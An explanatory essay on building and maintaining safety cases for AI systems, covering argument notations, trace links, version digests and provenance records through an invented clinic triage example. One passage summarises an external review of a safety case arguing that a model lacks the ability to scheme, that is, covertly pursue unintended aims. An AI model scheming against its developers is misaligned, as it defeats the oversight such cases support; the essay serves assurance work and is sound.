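# Tracing safety arguments to the data, models and tests of AI systems

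## Safety arguments, AI artifacts and trace links

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, automotive, nuclear, air, medical, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that use them, and in several of these a regulator reviews the case before accepting the system. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, described the change in European regulation behind the practice. Regulators had expected firms to comply with prescriptive safety codes, but came to expect developers and operators to argue themselves that their systems were safe enough. Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which also covers arguments about security and other properties.

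AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, and their evidence can go out of date quickly. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) points out that an AI system's behaviour varies with its prompts, and its risks shift with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), scaffolding (the software around the model) and the setting in which people use it. A team can change any of these in an afternoon, and earlier test results may then no longer describe the system in use. To work out which claims still hold, whoever maintains the safety case needs a record of the data, model version, settings and test run behind each one.

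### Claims, evidence, assumptions and context

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "all identified hazards are adequately managed". Evidence is what the author offers to support a claim. De la Vara, Nair and colleagues, in *Towards a Model-Based Evolutionary Chain of Evidence for Compliance with Safety Standards*, define it as information or artifacts that help build confidence in the system's safe operation. This wording is deliberately modest because safety evidence can seldom prove a claim outright. An assumption is a statement that the author takes as true without supporting it. Context fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms, for example by specifying which system, hazards and operating limits the claim covers. Each of these elements is an argument node.

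The most common way to draw such an argument is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a rectangle called a goal holds a claim, a parallelogram called a strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a circle called a solution refers to an item of evidence. A SupportedBy arrow runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and an InContextOf arrow runs from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions or justifications. Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the node they attach to.

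Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a notation from the safety firm Adelard, has fewer parts. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, sub-claims, arguments or evidence support each claim. An optional argument node explains the approach, and an evidence node usually summarises a report and links to it. The claim itself can include contextual material. Rushby (2024), summarising a stricter method built on CAE, treats assumptions as marked claims, so they need no symbol of their own either.

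A diagram in either notation records what its author asserts. Whether the evidence is good enough remains for the reader to judge.

### Links inside the argument and links that leave it

An artifact is anything that people produce or use in building and testing the system, such as a requirement, a dataset, a model, a configuration file or a test result. It can be any size, from a single requirement to a document that contains four hundred of them.

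A trace link is a specified association between a source artifact and a target artifact, according to the standard definition quoted in *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015). In a safety case, the source is usually an argument node, and the target is a file, log or report in the project's engineering record.

In GSN, by contrast, an arrow from a goal to a solution stays inside the argument and records the author's view that this evidence supports this claim. Readers have to leave the diagram to reach the evidence itself, and the notation gives them little help in finding it. One of the working group's own examples of a solution is a circle containing the words "Fault Tree for Hazard H1", which don't specify the version of the fault tree or the failure rates used in it.

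Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), who include the originators of GSN, acknowledge in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* that both GSN and CAE describe evidence in ordinary language, with no built-in way to trace from the description to the actual artifact. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *ACCESS* that this is because engineers first used these notations to produce physical documents, which refer to other documents by name. This is a problem because, as they put it, assurance cases are not self-contained. To evaluate one properly, an assessor has to find and check the requirements, designs and analyses it depends on, and do so again when they change.

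The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, issued the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a common data model for assurance cases in which an evidence node can point to a record of an artifact's location and format. Some commercial editors supply the link that the notation lacks. Adelard's ASCE, for example, links to the underlying evidence and tracks changes in it. Jaradat and Graydon, in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed a lighter method that adds a few lines of annotation to each node. In their example, a fuel level monitor for heavy road vehicles, the node for a control flow analysis lists the analysis's inputs, which are version 1.5 of a model checker and version 1.0 of the software architecture. Once the architecture moves to version 1.1, a program can compare the version numbers and flag the analysis as out of date. They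 had not yet built or tried the checks, but the principle is old, and they note that the software build tool `make` already works this way.

Trace links are arguably also more useful when they start from the safety argument than when they are spread evenly over a project. At the seminar that Cleland-Huang and colleagues report, Cleland-Huang observed that certifying bodies tend to demand links between almost every pair of artifact types while giving weak reasons for each, and that manufacturers respond by delivering only some of them. Cleland-Huang suggested concentrating the effort on hazards, claims and the evidence for those claims. A link that starts from a claim has a clear reason, because changing the artifact could undermine the claim.

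### The argument as a configuration

A trace link must connect two identifiable things. To identify the parts of a safety argument, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) borrows from configuration management, the engineering discipline of recording which parts make up a product at a given moment and how they fit together. A configuration item is a part that engineers can uniquely identify at a given reference point, and a configuration relationship is an established connection between such items.

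Kelly and McDermid applied both terms to the safety argument. They define its configuration as "the totality and the inter-relationships of the requirements, argument ..." at a given reference point. Each node of a GSN diagram, whether goal, strategy, solution, context or assumption, is a configuration item, and each arrow is a configuration relationship.

When someone revises the hazard analysis, an engineer can identify the context node that changed and follow the arrows from it to the nodes to examine next. The argument also has versions, so a team can tell which one it approved in March and which nodes differ today.

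Kelly and McDermid acknowledged that a goal structure records only some of the dependencies in a safety case. It leaves out those between pieces of evidence, among others. In their example, figures from a failure modes and effects analysis, a table of how components can fail, are used in a fault tree. If an engineer revises the table, the fault tree may be wrong, but no arrow in the argument connects the two. They advised recording such dependencies in a separate data model and resolving them before using the goal structure to assess the change.

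This omission matters much more for a system built with machine learning. Two test results that look independent in the diagram may both come from the same trained model and the same scoring program. A configuration that covers only the argument does not show this shared origin, so it must also include the artifacts as items and the trace links as relationships.

### Why maintenance fails

Kelly and McDermid built their model because safety engineers had trouble keeping safety cases accurate. They identified four causes of this problem from the published literature and discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce.

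People fail to recognise that a change matters. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in train cabs. The safety argument rests on drivers heeding the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. The argument then no longer holds, even though no one has altered the equipment.

Even when engineers spot a change, they have trouble tracing its indirect effects because text-heavy safety cases obscure which parts depend on which. They must then decide how much of the case to revise, if any, and they often do not record their reasons, which leaves later readers with little reason to trust the result.

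The remaining cause is missing information. In many safety cases of the time, authors treated context as common knowledge and left assumptions implicit, so anyone assessing a change had to begin with what Kelly and McDermid call "detective work". This is probably the most serious of the four causes because it makes the others harder to fix. If an assumption was never recorded, an engineer cannot recognise a threat to it or trace what depends on it.

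Kelly and McDermid do not count how often each problem occurs, and they spoke with engineers at only one company. A later review supports their general account, however. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewed 65 papers published between 2000 and 2020 and found 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases, most with tool support. It also reports that safety engineers in industry still maintained safety cases by hand, which was costly and led to errors.

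Unrecorded context is just as easy to find in safety arguments for AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents their findings. The reviewers praised the argument's clarity, but they could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with some 185,000 employees.

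The reviewers worked mainly from published documents and had little contact with Google DeepMind, so the company may have a fuller description in private. But a reader who has only the published argument cannot tell whether the claim would still cover the model if it were given a new tool. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had informed a deployment decision or was a research exercise.

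*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, sets a stricter standard for the top claim. The claim should identify the system and model versions, the range of tasks, the tools, the operating domain, who has authority over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk. Few of these are properties of the model alone, and several can change without anyone retraining it.

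### An invented example: sorting a clinic's messages

The following system, its clinic and all its figures are invented. Adult patients send written messages to a clinic. A language model assistant marks each message by urgency, so that staff read the urgent ones first, and sends the patient a short acknowledgement. The safety case has this argument:

| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| G1 (top claim) | The assistant is acceptably safe for sorting adult patients' messages by urgency at this clinic. |
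| G2 (claim) | It marks fewer than 1% of urgent messages as routine. |
| E1 (evidence for G2) | A test on 3,000 urgent messages, with 18 misses. |
| G3 (claim) | It gives a drug dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to elicit one. |
| E2 (evidence for G3) | A test of 5,000 attempts, with 1 failure. |
| G4 (claim) | The fine-tuning data covers the clinic's 12 message types. |
| E3 (evidence for G4) | A coverage report that counts the training examples of each type. |
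| A1 (assumption) | Messages are in English and from adults. |
| C1 (context) | The deployed configuration. |

G2, G3 and G4 support G1. A1 and C1 attach to G1, and therefore apply to everything below it.

The observed miss rate in E1 is 0.6%, but a test of limited size could have produced a low rate by luck, so the clinic relies on a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.9%. If the true miss rate were that high, a test of 3,000 messages would produce 18 or fewer misses only about one time in twenty. Three more misses would have raised the bound to just over 1% and left G2 without support.

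E2 has an even smaller margin. One failure in 5,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.95 per 1,000, just within the limit in G3, and a second failure would have raised it to about 1.26. Both calculations also assume that the test items are independent draws from the kinds of messages or attempts the assistant will encounter in use. With margins this small, a modest change to the model or to how the clinic scores its tests could reverse a conclusion.

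These are the artifacts behind the argument:

- the base model snapshot, one fixed version of a supplier's general-purpose model, as opposed to a product name whose content the supplier can change
- the fine-tuning data, a set of past messages that clinicians have labelled by urgency
- the tuned weights, the numerical parameters that result from training the base model on that data
- the configuration file, with the standing instructions to the model and settings such as the cut-off for "urgent"
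- the output filter, a separate program that blocks replies containing a drug dose
- the test sets, one of urgent messages and one of attempts to elicit a dose
- the scoring scripts, which turn raw outputs into counts of misses and failures
- the judge model, a second language model that reads each reply in the dose test and decides whether it contains a dose
- the software environment, meaning the libraries, drivers and hardware on which everything runs

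As written, the argument has no trace link to any of them. C1 consists only of the phrase "the deployed configuration", which applies equally to the system the clinic tested and to whatever it deploys next month.

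## Deciding what each part of the argument should link to

Engineers have long had a method for linking requirements to conventional software. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the version in DO-178C, a standard for aviation software. Engineers start with high-level requirements, which say what the software must do. Because these are often too vague to program from, they divide the software into components and write low-level requirements for each one. DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". A programmer then writes the code and typically creates the trace link by putting the requirement's identifier in a comment above the function that implements it.

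The comment proves very little, but it makes someone think about why the code is there. Missing links also help engineers find problems. Code that they cannot trace to any requirement may be unnecessary, or may do something nobody wanted. If no code traces back to a requirement, someone has often forgotten to implement it.

### Why the method breaks down for neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends largely on weights learned from examples. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally cannot write low-level requirements for the tasks they give to such networks. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" into pieces precise enough to program, they could write the program by hand and would not need a network. Computer vision engineers tried this for decades, and neural networks then outperformed their programs.

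Aravantinos and Diehl therefore look for whatever gives the training software enough information to produce the network. They find three artifacts that together take the place of low-level requirements and software design:

- the training dataset
- the architecture, meaning the layers of operations that make up the network
- the learning configuration, meaning everything else that affects training, such as the loss function (a formula for how wrong an output is), the training settings, the random seeds, and the versions of software and hardware

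Together, these should be enough to identify the trained network uniquely. In practice the learning configuration tends to be scattered over several files.

Source code splits into architecture code and weights. People still write the architecture code, which runs in the finished product, but training produces the weights, which determine most of what the network does. Test datasets replace the tests of high-level requirements, although nobody can expect a network to pass every case. Low-level requirements disappear, and so do their tests.

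Applying this mapping to the clinic's message-sorting assistant shows that the clinic's list of artifacts is missing the fine-tuning settings. The list includes the base model, the fine-tuning data and the tuned weights, but without the settings, the clinic cannot say exactly how it got those weights.

Some of the new links are easy to record, such as the one from the weights to the version of the dataset that produced them, though developers easily lose track of it. Links from requirements to training data are harder. If a network has to work on urban streets, every image in its dataset will be urban, so linking the requirement to the whole dataset does not justify any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl propose putting a "domain coverage model" between the requirements and the data, which divides the domain into parts such as roundabouts and one-way streets.

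### Linking each version to the one before

Aravantinos and Diehl reject linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron. Training software could in theory record such links, but a reviewer would learn nothing from them. A link from a requirement to a weight would be uninformative for the same reason.

They suggest tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Engineers arrive at a network by trial and error, so the only justification they can give for a version is that it works better than the last one. The links work like this:

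1. The team chooses one metric that suits the task. For a car, it might penalise mistaking a pedestrian for a car more than the reverse.
2. The team measures each version and links the metric value to the weights and architecture that produced it.
3. The team links each new version to its predecessor and to the predecessor's metric value.
4. A reviewer compares the two values to see whether the change was an improvement.

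If the team changes the metric partway through, it has to check the whole chain again.

Suppose the clinic's first version misses 96 of 3,000 urgent messages. The clinic adds 400 training examples about chest pain, and the second version misses 51. It then lowers the cut-off for "urgent", and the third version misses 20. The links show what the clinic changed each time and how many fewer messages it missed as a result. These 3,000 messages must be different from the ones in E1, the test behind the clinic's claim about missed messages. Aravantinos and Diehl likewise have engineers use a validation set to improve the design, and use the test set only when they plan no more changes.

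Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer can cheat by delivering only the final version and claiming it was the first attempt. They consider making developers start from a catalogue of approved simple networks and add one layer at a time. But this may be too restrictive, because some designs only show their benefits once they have enough layers.

Hidden trials can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the assistant missed 1% of urgent messages, making G2, the claim that it misses fewer than 1%, false. It would still have only about a one in eighty chance of missing 18 or fewer in a single test of 3,000 messages. If a developer tried twenty versions with this same error rate on the test and reported the best result, the chance that it would be 18 or fewer misses would be over one in five, assuming the versions made their errors independently. Similar versions tend to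 make the same errors, which would lower that chance, but it would still be well above one in eighty. An assessor who saw only the best result could not detect the problem.

Aravantinos and Diehl also assume that the dataset never changes, and acknowledge that this is untrue of most real projects. Their scheme doesn't cover training steps that served some other task, so it excludes the earlier training of any network built on an existing model. The clinic's chain can therefore start only at its first fine-tuned version. A supplier may also refuse to share its chain because it could reveal trade secrets.

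The SAFECOMP conference rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews in an appendix. One reviewer objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements. The same reviewer praised the links between versions, while another complained that the paper did not propose or evaluate a concrete metric.

The objection about training data is correct, and a similar one applies to the links between versions. Those links can show that each version was better than the last, but not that the final one is good enough. If the clinic's misses had fallen from 96 to 51 to 40, each new version would have been an improvement, but the assistant would still have missed more than 1% of urgent messages. G2 therefore also needs a link to a test result that meets its limit.

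### Three places where a trace could end

Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán raised the same problem a year earlier, in an abstract in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017). Their example is a requirement that a self-driving car stop for crossing pedestrians. The trace leads to an image recognition network, which nobody can review like ordinary code or test exhaustively. They suggest research into three places where such a trace could end: a "safety cage" around the network, a model of the network that people can interpret, or the examples used to train and test it. They do not say what an assessor could conclude from each, but much of this can be inferred from the type of artifact.

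**A safety cage** is a set of checks around the network that can block or override it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of argument templates from Adelard, build a monitor of this kind from recovery actions and separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. If the cage is ordinary software, engineers can write low-level requirements for it and trace them to code as usual. An assessor could then conclude that certain outputs will be blocked whatever the network's weights are, but would learn nothing about how well the network performs within those limits.

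The clinic's output filter is a safety cage for G3, the claim about drug doses. It can only stop doses it recognises, and a filter that looks for "mg" would let through "take two more tablets". The clinic has no equivalent for G2 because a simple set of rules can't recognise every urgent message, which is why the clinic needs a language model.

**An interpretable model** could be a readable decision tree that imitates the network. An assessor could use it to judge why the network treats certain messages as urgent. The conclusion holds only where the tree and the network agree, so the link should also include evidence of how closely they match.

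**Training examples** would let an assessor conclude that the developer gave the network relevant material, such as pictures of pedestrians at dusk, but not that the network learned from it. Borg and colleagues group training and test examples together, but a test example with its recorded output shows what the network did in that case.

Where a trace should end depends on the claim. G4 is only about whether the fine-tuning data covers the clinic's 12 message types, so its trace can end at the training data. G2 is about how the assistant behaves, so its trace has to reach test results.

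### Five types of link

If a link records only that two things are connected, an engineer who sees a change at one end still has to work out what to do about it. Sahar Kokaly of General Motors, in another abstract that Antoniol and colleagues published, suggests attaching information to each link about which changes matter, so that engineers can ignore, for example, a change of name. Giving each link a type is a simple way to do some of this. Five types are enough for the clinic:

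| Node | Link type | Artifact at the far end | What a change there means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | supported by | The stored result or report behind the claim | The claim may have lost its support. Compare the new result with the claim's limit. |
| Assumption | valid under | A record of the conditions in which people use the system | The assumption may be false, even if no test result has changed. |
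| Context | configured by | The model, settings and surrounding software in use | The claim now covers a different system. |
| Evidence | measured on | The system version and data that the test used | The result describes the old version. Run the test again. |
| Evidence | derived from | The scripts and tools that turned raw outputs into a result | The calculation may be wrong. Repeat it on the stored outputs. |

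"Derived from" can also connect two artifacts. The clinic's tuned weights, for example, are derived from the base model, the fine-tuning data and the training settings.

The clinic's links then look like this, assuming that the dose test ran with the output filter switched on:

| Node | Link type | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| G2 (missed urgent messages) | supported by | Result file: 18 misses in 3,000 |
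| G3 (drug doses) | supported by | Result file: 1 failure in 5,000 |
| G4 (coverage of message types) | supported by | Coverage report |
| E1 (urgent-message test) | measured on | Tuned weights, configuration file, software environment, urgent-message test set |
| E1 | derived from | Scoring script |
| E2 (dose test) | measured on | Tuned weights, configuration file, output filter, software environment, dose test set |
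| E2 | derived from | Judge model, scoring script |
| E3 (coverage report) | measured on | Fine-tuning data |
| E3 | derived from | List of 12 message types, counting script |
| A1 (English, adults only) | valid under | Registration rules, monthly log of message languages |
| C1 (deployed configuration) | configured by | Tuned weights, configuration file, output filter, software environment |

G1, the top claim, has no row because its support comes from G2, G3 and G4.

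Distinguishing "measured on" from "derived from" can save the clinic a lot of work. If the clinic replaces the judge model, it can have the new judge read the 5,000 stored replies without running the assistant again. If it changes the tuned weights, it has to repeat the whole test, because the stored replies came from a model it no longer uses.

C1 identifies the tuned weights the clinic is using, while E1 and E2 identify the ones it tested. If the versions differ, the clinic is using evidence about one system to support a claim about another. Looking for a mismatch is probably the most useful check in the table. It only requires comparing version names, but C1 has to include one.

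Assumption A1 is harder to link because no artifact can guarantee who will write to the clinic next month. But the clinic can link it to the registration rules and a log of the languages in its messages. If the clinic starts accepting children as patients, none of the test results will reveal the problem, but the registration rules will change and someone will have to review A1.

Filling in the table also shows that the clinic's original list is missing two more artifacts, the definition of the 12 message types and the script that counts them. If someone splits "medication" into two types, the coverage report is out of date even though the training data has not changed.

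### How the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel stores these links

The clinic could keep its links in a spreadsheet, but other people's tools could not interpret them. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the Object Management Group (OMG), offers a standard format. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the current formal version, and version 2.4 as a beta.

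SACM 2.3 separates the argument from the artifacts. In the argument, a Claim contains a statement and an ArtifactReference cites an artifact. An AssertedEvidence relationship connects the reference to a claim it supports, and an AssertedContext relationship connects it to a claim whose scope it sets. OMG notes that a declaration of evidence is its author's assertion. The same is true of an arrow in GSN.

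On the other side, an Artifact has a version and a date. OMG defines several further elements that describe where it came from:

- a Resource gives its location, such as a file path
- an Event records when someone created, modified or revoked it
- an Activity records the work that used or produced it, with start and end times
- a Technique names the method
- a Participant names a person, organisation or tool involved

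For E1, the clinic would create an ArtifactReference that cites the result file, perhaps as version 3, dated 14 March. The test run would be an Activity, with the tuned weights, configuration file and test set as inputs and the result file as output. An AssertedEvidence relationship would connect the reference to G2. An assessor could then trace the claim to the file, the test that produced it, and that test's inputs.

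In SACM, AssertedEvidence represents "supported by", and AssertedContext can represent both "configured by" and "valid under". SACM has no dedicated element for "measured on" or "derived from", so the clinic would have to use a general relationship between artifacts and explain its meaning in the name and description. Another organisation might call the same relationship "tested with", and a program would not treat the two names as equivalent.

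Version 2.3 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) also lets an author mark a claim as needing support, true by definition, or defeated by counter-evidence. If the clinic repeated the urgent-message test and found 60 misses, it could mark G2 as defeated while it decided what to do.

The version and date are both optional, however, so an artifact record can follow the standard and still not identify which version the argument relies on. Even if someone fills in "version 3", the file can change while the label stays the same. According to OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, SACM 2.4 replaces the artifact's date with a release date for the version, and lets an artifact point to an external document or part of one. An artifact could then point to a particular section of a long test report, but its version label could still be wrong.

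### What AMLAS requires at each stage

SACM provides a place for artifacts but doesn't specify which ones a machine learning project should have. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists them. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides the work into six stages. Each stage has required artifacts and an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks that developers fill in with details of their own system.

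| Stage | Artifacts that define the scope | Artifacts that support the claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the machine learning component; the safety requirements given to that component | None at this stage; later stages supply the support |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the model | Results of validating those requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements; development, internal test and verification datasets; log of how the team generated the data | Justification of the data requirements; results of validating the data |
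| 4. Learning | The model; internal test data | Model development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Verification data | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Operational scenarios; log of expected erroneous behaviour | Results of testing the model within the whole system |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a car has to detect stop signs. In stage 1, a blank context node becomes "System and architecture report 2.04", which is more specific than the clinic's C1. The example also sets three safety requirements. The car must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

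In stage 2, they turn these into one measurable target, which is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how accurately it places them. The developer has to justify that 0.90 is high enough to meet all three safety requirements. In the clinic's terms, the target is derived from those requirements. The 80 metres depends on the car's speed and braking, so someone would have to work out the target again if the manufacturer allowed a higher speed.

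AMLAS does refine the requirements, but this is consistent with Aravantinos and Diehl. Engineers can use a target of 0.90 to judge a network but not to work out how to program one, so the data still has to serve as the detailed specification.

AMLAS also partly addresses the problem of hidden trials. In stage 4, developers must record and justify their key decisions in a development log, which a dishonest developer could still falsify. In stage 5, the developers must have no access to the verification data, and the team must record in a separate log how it kept the data from them. A developer who secretly tries twenty versions then cannot choose the one that happens to do best on that data. This protection works only if the developers really have no access to the data and the team does not reuse it after every failure.

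The guidance itself shows how easily links go wrong when people maintain them by hand. Hawkins and colleagues label the artifacts with letters, from [A] to [HH], and some references use the wrong label. The instructions for testing a model refer to the internal test data as [H], the label for the safety requirements, instead of [O]. They also refer to the selected model as [M], the label for a report on the data requirements. A human reader can guess which artifact is meant, but a program that followed the letters would reach the wrong one.

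Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS mainly concerns traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. The clinic could still follow much of it for its own fine-tuning data and tests. But it could not produce the stage 3 artifacts for the base model, because the supplier chose the base model's training data and the clinic has only the finished model.

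## Recording a link to one exact version

The clinic's table of links records that test E1 used the "tuned weights" and the "configuration file", but not which versions. Engineers usually identify the version by a name, such as a file path, a version label or "latest model". If someone later changes the artifact that the name refers to, the name no longer identifies the version used in the test.

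A version tag can be moved to different code, as happened in an attack in March 2025. Software projects on GitHub use a small program called `tj-actions/changed-files` when they build and test their code, and they usually request it by a version tag. According to a mailing list discussion hosted by Openwall (2025), someone pointed all 361 of the program's tags at one malicious commit (a saved state of the code), which contained a script that could leak passwords and keys. Projects that requested a version they had used safely before then received the attacker's code. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, told users to replace any secrets they found exposed. Git identifies every commit by a digest, and a project that had requested the program by the digest of an earlier commit would have kept receiving the old code.

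People who change what a name refers to usually mean well. Suppose E1 links to a file called `urgent_test_result.json`. In April an engineer tests an experimental version of the assistant, and the test program saves its result under the same name. The link still opens, but the file now reports 12 misses in 3,000 by a model that the clinic never deployed. A link to a dashboard can go wrong without anyone making a mistake, because the page always shows the current month's figures. In both cases a dead link would do less harm, because the reader would notice it.

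### How a digest fixes the version

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from an artifact's content. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same content always gives the same digest, and changing one digit in the result file gives a completely different one. Docker's *Image digests* explains how digests differ from tags for container images, which package a program with the libraries it needs. People can reuse or change a tag such as `nginx:latest`, but a digest always refers to the same image.

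To check a link, a reader recomputes the file's digest and compares it with the recorded one. If the two differ, the file is not the one the author relied on.

A digest can't stop anyone from overwriting the file or help the reader find the original. The link therefore also needs a location, and the clinic has to keep old versions for as long as the argument relies on them. A digest also doesn't show whether a change matters. If an engineer adds a comment to the configuration file, its digest changes even though the assistant behaves as before. This causes some unnecessary reviews, but that is safer than missing a change that matters.

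The method also requires a copy of the file to compute the digest from. The clinic has its tuned weights, but a developer who uses a model only through a supplier's online service has no such copy.

### A complete evidence record for E1

An evidence record stores a result with the digests of the inputs that produced it. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) proposes a format for recording the automated checks a team runs before releasing an AI system. The record below adapts the paper's fields to E1 and adds the argument node, the result file and the stored outputs. The values are invented and the digests are shortened.

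| Field | Value for E1 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Argument node | E1, supporting G2 | Connects the record to the safety case |
| Measurement | 18 misses in 3,000 | The result itself |
| Decision rule | Pass if the 95% upper bound is below 1% | Shows how the clinic turned the count into a verdict |
| Status | Pass | The verdict |
| Result file | Version 3, `5e0c…` | Fixes the file that a reader will open |
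| Stored outputs | `b27a…` | Allows the clinic to score the same outputs again |
| Tuned weights | `9c41…` | Input: the model tested |
| Configuration file | `03fd…` | Input: instructions and the cut-off for "urgent" |
| Software environment | `e816…` | Input: digest of the container image |
| Urgent-message test set | `71bb…` | Input: the 3,000 messages |
| Scoring script | `c5d2…` | Input: the program that counted the misses |
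| Deployment context | `48a9…` | Digest of a description of the intended use, setting and risk level |
| Contract | `f130…` | Digest of the rules for this test: its declared dependencies, maximum age and permitted signers |
| Time of run | 14 March, 16:20 | Allows the clinic to see when the result is too old |
| Executor | The clinic's test server | Identifies who or what ran the test |
| Signature | Made with the test server's key | Reveals any later edit to the record |

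The five inputs are the declared dependencies of E1, and they match its "measured on" and "derived from" links. The base model and the fine-tuning data are not listed because they affected the test only through the tuned weights. A separate record of the training run would list them as inputs and `9c41…` as the output. A program could then match the digest in the two records and trace E1 back to the training data.

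Without the decision rule, which is easy to leave out, a reader can't see why 18 misses counted as a pass. If the clinic later relied on the observed rate instead of the upper bound, 25 misses would also pass, and a record without the rule would not show that the standard had dropped.

The test server adds a digital signature to the record using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the server signed the record and that nobody has edited it since, but the signature doesn't show that the server counted correctly.

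### Typing, generating or capturing the links

The oldest way to fill in these fields is for engineers to type them. Engineers know things that no log contains, such as that E1 is meant to support G2 and that G2 has a limit of 1%. But they forget inputs or don't know about them, and they mistype labels, as the wrong letters in the AMLAS guidance show. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla advise against writing lists of dependencies by hand.

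Another way is to generate links from a model of the system, meaning a machine-readable description of its components and how they connect. If the clinic's description listed the particular weights, configuration file and software environment that make up the classifier, a program could create the links for C1 and recreate them after every revision. These links can only be as complete as the description. If someone changed the cut-off for "urgent" directly on the server, the description and the links would both be out of date, even though they still matched each other.

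Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a related design in which a language model drafts parts of the argument and links them to documents it has retrieved. A separate program with fixed rules rejects any claim that has neither a link to evidence nor a label marking it as an assumption for a person to approve. For every node that the AI writes, the system must record the versions of the model and the prompt, the documents retrieved, and any human edits. Moghaddam gives worked examples but no measurements. The rules can check that a link exists and leads to an approved source, but a person still has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

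The remaining way is to capture links while the pipeline runs. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with yProv4ML, a Python library. The researchers trained a simple linear regression and saved the data, the preparation steps and the resulting formula. They then repeated the recorded steps in a spreadsheet and got the same formula. This is a good test of a record, because a missing step would probably have led to a different formula. The same test would be much harder to pass with a language model.

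Capture misses whatever the software does not observe. In Vonderhaar and colleagues' example code, the engineer has to write one line for each dataset, and if they forget a line, that input goes unrecorded. They also say that several popular tracking tools, including MLflow, Data Version Control (DVC) and Weights & Biases, are not built to handle details such as preparation steps or the choice of input features. A tool that logged every file the test opened would miss less, but it still could not identify which claim the result supports. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* and found that existing mechanisms rarely connect a model's history with evidence of compliance.

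The clinic would probably do best to combine manual entry with automatic capture. An engineer would enter the argument node and the decision rule once, and the pipeline would fill in the digests, the time and the executor on every run.

### How PROV, OpenLineage and in-toto represent lineage

Lineage is the record of which inputs and steps produced an artifact. Several standards exist for storing it, and using one lets other people's tools read the clinic's records.

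PROV is a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three basic types: an entity is a thing, an activity is something that happens over a period of time, and an agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility. In PROV's own notation, part of E1's record looks like this:

```
entity(clinic:weights-7, [clinic:sha256="9c41..."])
specializationOf(clinic:weights-7, clinic:latest-weights)
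activity(clinic:urgent-test-0314)
used(clinic:urgent-test-0314, clinic:weights-7)
entity(clinic:result-3, [clinic:sha256="5e0c...", clinic:node="E1"])
wasGeneratedBy(clinic:result-3, clinic:urgent-test-0314)
```

The test used version 7 of the weights and generated version 3 of the result. The second line separates the exact version from the name, which can change. Moreau and Missier illustrate this relation, called specialization, with the BBC's news page, where the page as it stood on 23 March 2012 is a specialization of the page in general. The clinic should attach the test to `weights-7` and never to `latest-weights`. PROV has no built-in field for a digest or an argument node, so the clinic added `clinic:sha256` and `clinic:node`, which the standard does not define.

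Moreau and Missier also warn that a thing does not necessarily derive from everything used while producing it. A test may load a file that has no effect on the result, so a captured list of inputs can include irrelevant files as well as omit relevant ones.

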